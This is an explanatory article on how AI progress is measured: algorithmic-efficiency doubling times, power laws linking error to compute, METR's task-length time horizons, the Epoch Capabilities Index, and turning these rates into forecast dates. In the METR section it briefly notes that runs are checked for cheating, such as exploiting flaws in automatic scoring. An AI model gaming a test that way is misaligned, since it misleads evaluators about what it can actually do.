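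The result depends on some small decisions. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the doubling time about 18 months. The learning rate, which sets the size of a network's adjustments during training, had a bigger effect. Under the standard schedule, many of the newer networks reached the target accuracy at the 31st pass, when the learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value. Hernandez and Brown made the decline smoother. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, equivalent to one or two of the five and a half doublings they found, without meaningfully changing the final accuracy.

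Efficiency doubled at a similar rate, every 17 months, for a harder ImageNet target of 92.9%. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. Dollar costs can fall faster still, because they also depend on chips, cloud prices and how fully a program uses the hardware. Entrants in a public competition cut the cost of reaching the 92.9% target from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a more than 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running finished language models that match GPT-3.5 on a standard exam, and warns against comparing that figure with the one for training.

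None of these measurements covers the first time a system reaches a given level of performance, which matters most for forecasting new abilities. Hernandez and Brown think efficiency gains are probably larger before that point. They suggest, for example, that enlarging an earlier game-playing program to match AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, raises the opposite possibility, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. Neither work has data to settle the question.

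### Estimating efficiency from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu trained no networks. They collected published results on ImageNet, estimated the compute behind each, and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the date. The part of the equation that concerns compute is

effective compute (in logarithms) = constant + 0.154 × ln(compute) + 0.159 × (year − 2012)

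According to this equation, one year of new ideas raises accuracy as much as multiplying compute by 2.8 (adding 0.159 ÷ 0.154, or 1.03, to its logarithm), so the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data and got an average of nine months.

The 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, the short end would mean a more than ten-million-fold gain in efficiency, and the long end only a tenfold gain. The interval is wide because the halving time is the ratio of two uncertain numbers. One of them, the coefficient for the year, could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.21, and the halving time becomes very long as that coefficient approaches zero. The dataset was small, most of it came from the later years, and most papers did not state their total compute.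 Very different sets of coefficients fitted the results almost equally well. Newer networks also tend to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months lies inside this interval, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Erdil and Besiroglu still offer two reasons for the gap. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which old methods could also reach with somewhat more compute, so improvements in method look small. Their equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% and less than one month for 88%. But the easy target cannot be the main reason for the gap, because AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%, and at that level their equation still gives less than eight months, not 16.

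Their other reason is that Hernandez and Brown ran the old network on modern software, which made the starting point look better than it was. This probably explains part of the gap, because the new version of AlexNet began training from better initial settings than the original. However, faster software libraries mostly reduce training time, not the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted. The rest of the gap may just be noise, which the wide interval already allows for.

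### Language models and the effect of scale

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and an older collection of English. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Part of the gain may come from better training text, which their method cannot distinguish from better algorithms.

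At this rate, efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not seen a gain that large in their data. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to greater compute and the rest to algorithms.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency advantage over an LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Even with a generous allowance for untested improvements, the researchers could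 explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

Most of the remaining gain depended on the size of the training run. Today's language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In the experiments, this advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, it was about 77-fold. At the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training text.

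This finding complicates the idea of a steady rate of algorithmic progress. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer but had kept training larger models, its lead over the LSTM would have kept growing. Efficiency measured against the LSTM would then have risen every year, even though efficiency measured against the first transformers would not have changed. Some of the apparent doubling in efficiency may therefore result from the doubling in compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing. However, the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, fewer than half as many as AlexNet, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the models tested.

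*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress to compute. It reports that the training compute of leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared by all developers produced a gain of only 7.5-fold. But it also finds that the compute needed for a given capability differs by up to 61-fold between models, partly because developers keep some methods secret. The rate of algorithmic progress at any one company can therefore be far from the average for the whole field.

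Other recent work points to faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models of one generation share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This is equivalent to a halving time of less than five months.

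Because k is in the denominator of the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The first two generations of Llama imply a yearly gain of four- to fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year.

Newer publications have not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, or halving times between about eight months and two months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still includes the 8.4-month and nine-month figures in its pool of estimates. It is well established that efficiency has improved, and most estimates put the pace well ahead of Moore's law. But the range is so wide that the rate a forecaster chooses for a particular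 task largely determines the forecast.

### The power law between error and compute

To turn growth in compute into a forecast of scores, one needs to know how much compute a given improvement takes. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gathered this information from 1,058 papers. When they plotted the ImageNet error of published networks against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points scattered around a straight line with a slope of −0.11. Such a line is a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor:

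error ∝ compute^(−1/9)

At the estimated exponent of 9, halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute. The 95% interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 130 to 15,000. Compute explained 43% of the variation in performance between networks.

Thompson and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect compute to rise steeply as error falls. Deep networks work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows with at least the square of the number of examples. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data and 16 times the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 4. The measured exponent is much higher, which Thompson and colleagues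 take as a sign that better methods could still greatly reduce the compute needed.

Under a power law, the time needed to halve the error is the exponent multiplied by the doubling time of compute. With an exponent of 9 and a doubling every six months, the error halves in 54 months, or 4.5 years. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every nine months, compute contributes one sixth of a doubling each month and efficiency adds one ninth. "Effective compute", which combines the two, then doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year, and the error halves in 32 months, or 2.7 years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also gives about tenfold a year as a conservative estimate of the growth in effective compute.

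| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error | Years, from compute alone | Years, with efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (theoretical best) | 16 times | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 6.5 | 90 times | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 512 times | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 16,000 times | 7.0 | 4.2 |

The exponent of 6.5 follows from Erdil and Besiroglu's equation and applies only to the part of the error that more compute can remove. The exponents of 9 and 14 are both estimates by Thompson and colleagues. They got 9 by counting the arithmetic in a single pass through a network, and about 14 for ImageNet when they instead used the hardware and the length of training.

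With efficiency gains included, the 6.5 row gives an error-halving time of 23 months, the same as in the ImageNet contest. The match may be a coincidence, because the contest measured top-5 error and these studies measured top-1 error.

Adding the two rates could count some progress twice, since newer networks have both more compute and better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues checked for this by adding a time trend to their analysis. The dependence on compute did not weaken, and three years of better algorithms were worth as much as ten times the compute, equivalent to doubling compute about every 11 months. Gundlach and colleagues raise a more serious problem. If efficiency gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would reduce both rates.

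### The forecast cost of lower ImageNet error

Thompson and colleagues used their results to estimate the cost of further progress. They put the cost of training a network with the best top-1 error at the time, 11.5%, at about $1 million. An error of 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. An error of 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars, far more than the world produces in a year. They gave these figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to pay such sums.

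These prices depend heavily on the choice of curve. The 100,000-fold increase corresponds to an exponent of about 14. With an exponent of 9, an error of 5% would take only about 1,800 times the compute and cost around $2 billion. Thompson and colleagues also tried an exponential curve, which fitted the data about as well but implied a 10¹³-fold increase. The two curves' estimates therefore differed by a factor of 100 million, even though a 5% error was not far beyond past results.

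The error continued to fall. Erdil and Besiroglu's data include ViT-e, a 2022 Google network whose top-1 accuracy was 27.6 percentage points higher than AlexNet's, which puts its error at about 9%. Without any gain in efficiency, reducing the error from 11.5% to 9% should take about 9 times the compute if the exponent is 9 and about 30 times if it is 14. Compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years, which is between the two estimates. The result therefore fits the power law but is too close to the starting point to show which exponent is right. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about 44% of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e to compute, 42% to algorithms and 15% to larger training sets.

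The 5% error target turned out to be a poor test. Volkov and colleagues counted about 12% of the original labels as wrong, so a program that named every object correctly would miss the target.

Thompson and colleagues also warned that the cost of compute would soon halt progress by existing methods, but so far it has not. They estimated that reaching their 5% target would take about 10²⁸ operations, and training Grok 4 took about a twentieth of that. The comparison is rough, because they counted all the operations the hardware could have performed, including idle capacity. Still, companies have paid for training on a scale that looked prohibitive in 2020. They paid for language models, which have many uses, while nobody had a reason to spend such sums on labelling photographs. Whether compute keeps growing for a particular task depends on how much the result is worth to whoever pays for it.

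### Steady gains from exponential growth

With an exponent of 9, cutting a program's error rate from 10% to 5% takes 512 times the compute. Cutting it to 2.5% takes another 512-fold increase, or about 260,000 times the original amount. If compute doubles at regular intervals, the error rate also halves at regular intervals, but each halving adds half as many percentage points of accuracy as the one before.

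Fivefold annual growth in compute produces a straight line on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, because the scale rises with the logarithm of compute. This growth adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, each year, and better algorithms add another 0.30.

Compute has to grow exponentially just to maintain that straight line. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, its contribution would fall from 0.27 to 0.15 units. If developers added the same amount of compute every year, the total would rise to two, three and then four times the starting amount, and the yearly gains would be 0.12, 0.07 and 0.05 units. Progress would slow even without spending cuts, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

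## Task length and composite indexes

A percentage score cannot keep doubling, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To track progress for longer, METR measures task length instead of a percentage score, and Epoch AI combines many short-lived benchmarks into one index.

### How METR measures task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. The longest tasks take between eight and about 30 hours. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor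 of 30.

METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. METR estimated the length of about 24 of the 170 tasks because nobody produced a usable time for them.

Next, each AI system attempts the same tasks, with tools for running and editing code. METR now makes six separate runs per task and checks them for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring. It then fits a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures:

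ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with a one-hour horizon would then perform as follows.

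| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, about the same ratio that Kwa and colleagues found in their results. The 99% horizon would be 18 seconds, about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but this figure is only an extrapolation from the same curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it publishes new readings, explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

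The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each record-setting horizon against the system's release date and fit a straight line to the points. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from about two seconds for GPT-2 to around 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The points lie close to the line, and exponential growth fits them much better than linear growth.

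### Whose hours they are

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the machine works on it. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each project. On some repairs that METR needed in its own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take someone who knows the program 7 to 24 minutes.

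The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, systems did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. METR later found that success rates also drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

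If such differences only divide the horizon by a constant, they push the forecast date back without changing the doubling time. If the measured horizon is ten times too long, the date moves back by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues found little sign that the horizon grew more slowly on more realistic work, but they could not rule it out because their checks were small and could detect only large differences.

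### The 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. It had raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and had repaired or removed tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models.

| Model | Original estimate (minutes) | Revised estimate (minutes) | Revised interval |
|---|---|---|---|
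| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

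These rates lead to very different forecasts. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The faster rate comes from a short record, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. So part of the difference between the two versions comes from the change in tasks. But the original tasks had already shown faster growth since 2024, so that part of the finding does not depend on the revision.

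The measurements are weakest for the long tasks, because people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions and METR estimated the length of the other 26. In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the measurements, so the January figures are not final.

The newest model on METR's chart is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May 2026. Globaia, a website that summarises the chart, gives the model's time horizon as roughly 17 hours. When METR added the model, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time. It has no upper limit in principle, but any set of tasks can measure it only up to a point, because METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. Few tasks in the current set are still hard enough.

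If the reading is roughly right, it fits the faster rate. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling time of 89 days gives 15 or 16 hours by April 2026, while 196 days gives about nine hours. A single reading in the unreliable range cannot show which rate is correct, and by early September METR had added no later model to the chart. The chart was never a complete record of the best systems, because METR skips some releases for lack of time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

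### Other kinds of task

All of this concerns software and closely related work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same idea to published results on nine other benchmarks.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubled every 2 to 6 months |
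| Operating a computer by sight, or using websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar rate |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful value | none measurable |

They also estimated a horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system, which had improved much more slowly than the rest.

The second row shows that domains with the same growth rate can be at different levels. A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, and the researchers put computer use about two years behind. They suggest clumsy tools as one cause. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark where systems operate a desktop computer from screenshots, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where systems receive the structure of a web page as text.

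The time-horizon method failed on video, the case closest to computer vision. A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes to 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope would put its 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, a poor measure of its ability to understand film. METR's rule was to discard a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28.

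To check whether long videos simply contain a lot of irrelevant material, the researchers ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video are needed for the answer. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the model's success rate by less than one percentage point, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. They think the number of steps needed to answer a question does not grow with the length of the video. A person can also skip to the right place, so video length is a poor guide even to how long a person needs to answer.

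Image recognition may have the same problem. METR's researchers listed ImageNet and MNIST among the benchmarks they would like to try, because of their longer record. But people label most photographs in about the same time, whether an animal is in plain view or half hidden, so labeling time may not separate easy images from hard ones.

The growth rates in the first two rows are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts. For a school mathematics contest, the researchers assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For several others, they had only an overall percentage for each system, which was not enough to work out both the horizon and the steepness of the curve (β), so they assumed METR's usual β of 0.6. When they tested this shortcut on a programming benchmark with fuller data, it overstated the growth rate.

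The choice of benchmarks could also bias the result towards fast progress, since people tend to build tests where they expect improvement soon. The researchers point out that nursing and management, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States, are almost absent from the benchmarks. The comparison is decent evidence that software is not an outlier among tasks done mostly on a screen, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

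### An S-curve through METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, disputes that the growth is exponential. METR had tried fitting an S-curve and reported that its turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

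Ge and colleagues' S-curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a root mean squared error of about 5 minutes against 18. But they chose the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which amount to percentage errors. Five minutes is small beside GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes but as long as GPT-4's entire original horizon. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models and hardly at all on the first few years. They concede that this makes the comparison unfair.

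They also turn their hypothesis of successive S-curves into a formula, which splits a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without training in step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. The reasoning part is zero for models without that training. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

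Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because they think reasoning is useless without a strong base model but greatly improves one that has it. They also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows roughly exponentially until the last turning point, at a rate that falls as each part levels off. After that, the product flattens.

When this formula was fitted to METR's results, the base part turned in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning part was due to turn on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Fitting the same formula with exponential parts gave far larger errors.

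Ge and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their analysis. They judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and their two-part formula has more adjustable numbers than METR's line, which makes a close fit easier. Nobody has tested the assumption that the parts multiply. Two parts may also be too few, since better training data and many unpublished methods contributed to progress. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are. METR replies on its page of readings that it has seen no slowing, and that small changes in the data can drastically change the forecast from an S-curve fitted only to its rising half.

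Models released since then have gone well past the simple S-curve. Such a curve has its inflection point at half its final height. METR's original estimates on either side of the June 2025 inflection were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the ceiling must have been near 200 minutes. Ge and colleagues did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in their sample, although METR had published its horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks seven weeks before the date on the preprint. That estimate alone was weak evidence against the curve, because its interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of roughly 17 hours is about five times the ceiling. The revised tasks give higher values for recent models, but the increase is far too small to account for the difference.

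The two-part formula is harder to judge. It predicted no flattening before the middle of 2026, and METR's chart has no newer model to test that. Until then it stayed close to the seven-month exponential. Starting from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's roughly 162 minutes on the original tasks, doubling every seven months gives about four and a half hours in April 2026, so the actual measurement was far above both curves. Ge and colleagues were right that the forecasts were fragile, though so far the error has been in the opposite direction from the one they had in mind.

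### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for a machine, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

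They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, the same for all systems, that can bend wherever the data require it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Each system has its own ability, α. If METR's assumption held, f would be a straight line. It is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are only slightly harder for AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for them than going from 30-minute to 300-minute tasks.

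To test whether the bend improved predictions as well as fit, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curves to four fifths of the families of similar tasks and predicted the results on the rest. Their predictions were better than those of a slightly improved version of METR's method on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from six systems of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same curve.

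They also found that a system that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so repeated runs provide less information than their number suggests. In 83% of cases, a system's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the figure should have been about 60%.

None of this overturns the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian state that they do not challenge it. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to fit the curves, so the steady growth is not an artifact of either method. They also found something that helps to explain the trend. When they converted their ability scores into minutes with a single rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did.

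The published figures therefore behave like a general score of ability expressed in minutes, so equal multiples on METR's chart are roughly equal steps in ability. But for the GPT-4 generation, the stated number of minutes may not be the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time.

The flat stretch also raises a problem for future measurements. METR needs longer tasks to measure new systems, and difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the present limit of about 30 hours. If it rose more slowly, horizons would increase sharply even if the systems were not improving any faster, and if it rose more steeply, horizons would seem to stall. Human time may be an even worse guide outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

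### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index is meant to compare systems that were never given the same test, and it does not use how long tasks take people. GPT-2 would score zero on research-level mathematics problems, and the best current models would get nearly everything right on the tests used in 2019, so neither kind of benchmark can cover the whole period.

Ho and colleagues worked out the method, using 1,324 scores of 179 models. They assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and that

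score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50% on it. A computer adjusts all the capability and difficulty ratings together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model rates highly if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Both ratings can be estimated at once because different models take some of the same benchmarks. If one model took an easy and a medium benchmark, and another took the medium and a hard one, the shared benchmark puts all their results on one scale.

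The scores determine only relative differences in capability, so the scale's zero point and unit have to be chosen. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other values accordingly.

The best score on the index has risen along two fairly straight lines, the second steeper than the first. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best fit to scores from December 2021 to December 2025 rose 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year after that. The date of the change is uncertain by more than a year, and the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI split the record by type of model instead of by date. The best models without reasoning training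 gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, and reached 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

An acceleration around 2024 is fairly well supported, at least on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Ho and colleagues' method of detecting one gave false positives 38% of the time on artificial data in which progress was perfectly steady, but Epoch AI's later tests were stricter. Epoch AI refitted the curves to 2,000 random resamples of the record models, and two lines outperformed one in 80 to 90% of them, depending on the criterion. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the index and the logarithm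 of METR's horizon.

### What a straight line on the index means

The straight line is consistent with METR's exponential, just as steady Elo gains in chess are consistent with exponential gains in the odds of winning. METR's formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, but uses the logarithm of the horizon for capability and the logarithm of human completion time for difficulty. If a benchmark's difficulty rises by the same amount each time its tasks double in length, steady gains in capability are equivalent to a horizon that doubles at regular intervals.

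Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measurements, and tested it on the rest. The correlation was high (R² = 0.85). On that line, the best models' yearly gain of 0.55 units of capability corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months.

The doubling comes from METR's measurement of task length in minutes, so the index does not independently prove it. Without those minutes, the index can be rescaled to double at any rate. If we define X = e^C, the formula can be rewritten in terms of X and every predicted score stays the same, but X grows exponentially where C grew linearly. When C rises by 0.55 units a year, X doubles every 15 months. If Ho and colleagues had chosen a unit half as large, the same systems would have gained 1.1 units a year, and the new X would double in under eight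 months. No benchmark score could show that either rate was the right one.

The same freedom weakens the claim of acceleration, though less. The ratio between the two slopes stays the same if the zero moves or the unit changes size, but it can change if one part of the scale is stretched more than another, and the shape of the assumed curve determines how much each part is stretched. Lewis (2026), in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. He adds that the benchmarks depend substantially on the models they are used to measure. The index's agreement with METR's horizon somewhat supports the claim, but both rely heavily on mathematics and software, so a bend in one will tend to appear in the other.

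A single number also hides differences that matter for particular tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150.0 on the index, but METR's revised estimates of their horizons are 214 and 320 minutes, with wide, overlapping intervals. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's models did worse than the index predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, and better on a software benchmark, while Google's models tended to do the reverse. Anyone using the index to predict when a system will manage a visual task has to allow for such errors, and the index gives no estimate of their size for tasks outside its benchmarks.

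## From a doubling time to a date

Forecasters turn a measured rate of progress into a date by trend extrapolation, which assumes that the rate continues. They measure the present level of some quantity, decide what level a task requires, count the doublings between the two levels, and multiply by the doubling time:

date = now + doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

Suppose a vision system makes one mistake per thousand images and a job allows only one per million. Closing that gap takes a thousandfold improvement, or just under ten doublings. The table shows how long this would take if performance doubled every 20 months (close to the pace of the ImageNet contest), every seven months (METR's long-run rate for task length) or every four months (about the rate in some newer estimates).

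| Doubling time | Hundredfold | Thousandfold | Ten-thousandfold | Shift for each factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 11.1 years | 16.6 years | 22.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 7 months | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 4 months | 2.2 years | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |

O'Neill and colleagues expect a thousandfold gain within six years, which is the middle entry of this table. This forecast gives a date for a particular task only if someone shows that the task requires a thousandfold improvement.

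### How errors move the date

A tenfold error in the required level moves the date by the amount in the table's last column, however large the original gap was. Kwa and colleagues call their forecasts relatively robust because the shift at seven months per doubling is only about two years. That robustness depends on the short doubling time, since at 20 months per doubling the same error would move the date by five and a half years.

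An error in the doubling time moves the date more, because it is repeated with every doubling. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, so each month of error in the doubling time moves the date by about ten months.

METR's forecast started from the best 50% time horizon in February 2025, which was 56 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 170 hours, takes 7.5 doublings, so a doubling time of seven months puts month-long tasks in the middle of 2029. But Kwa and colleagues were confident only that the rate was between one and four doublings a year, which puts the date anywhere from early 2027 to the second half of 2032. When they fitted the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone, the date came about two and a half years earlier.

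Later measurements put models closer to month-long tasks, but the doubling time is still uncertain. In spring 2026, METR measured a time horizon of roughly 17 hours, which it considers unreliable. A working month is 3.3 doublings beyond that. Models would reach it in early 2027 at METR's fastest published doubling time of 89 days, or in early 2028 at its long-run doubling time of 196 days.

The required level is often the least certain of the three inputs. Someone who needs 80% reliability instead of 50% must wait for a 50% horizon about five times as long, which adds 16 months at seven months per doubling. For many jobs, nobody has measured what level would be enough.

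### What "sooner" is compared with

The claim that exponential progress makes a task due "sooner than expected" compares two dates. It is true of a particular forecast only if that forecast assumed slower progress.

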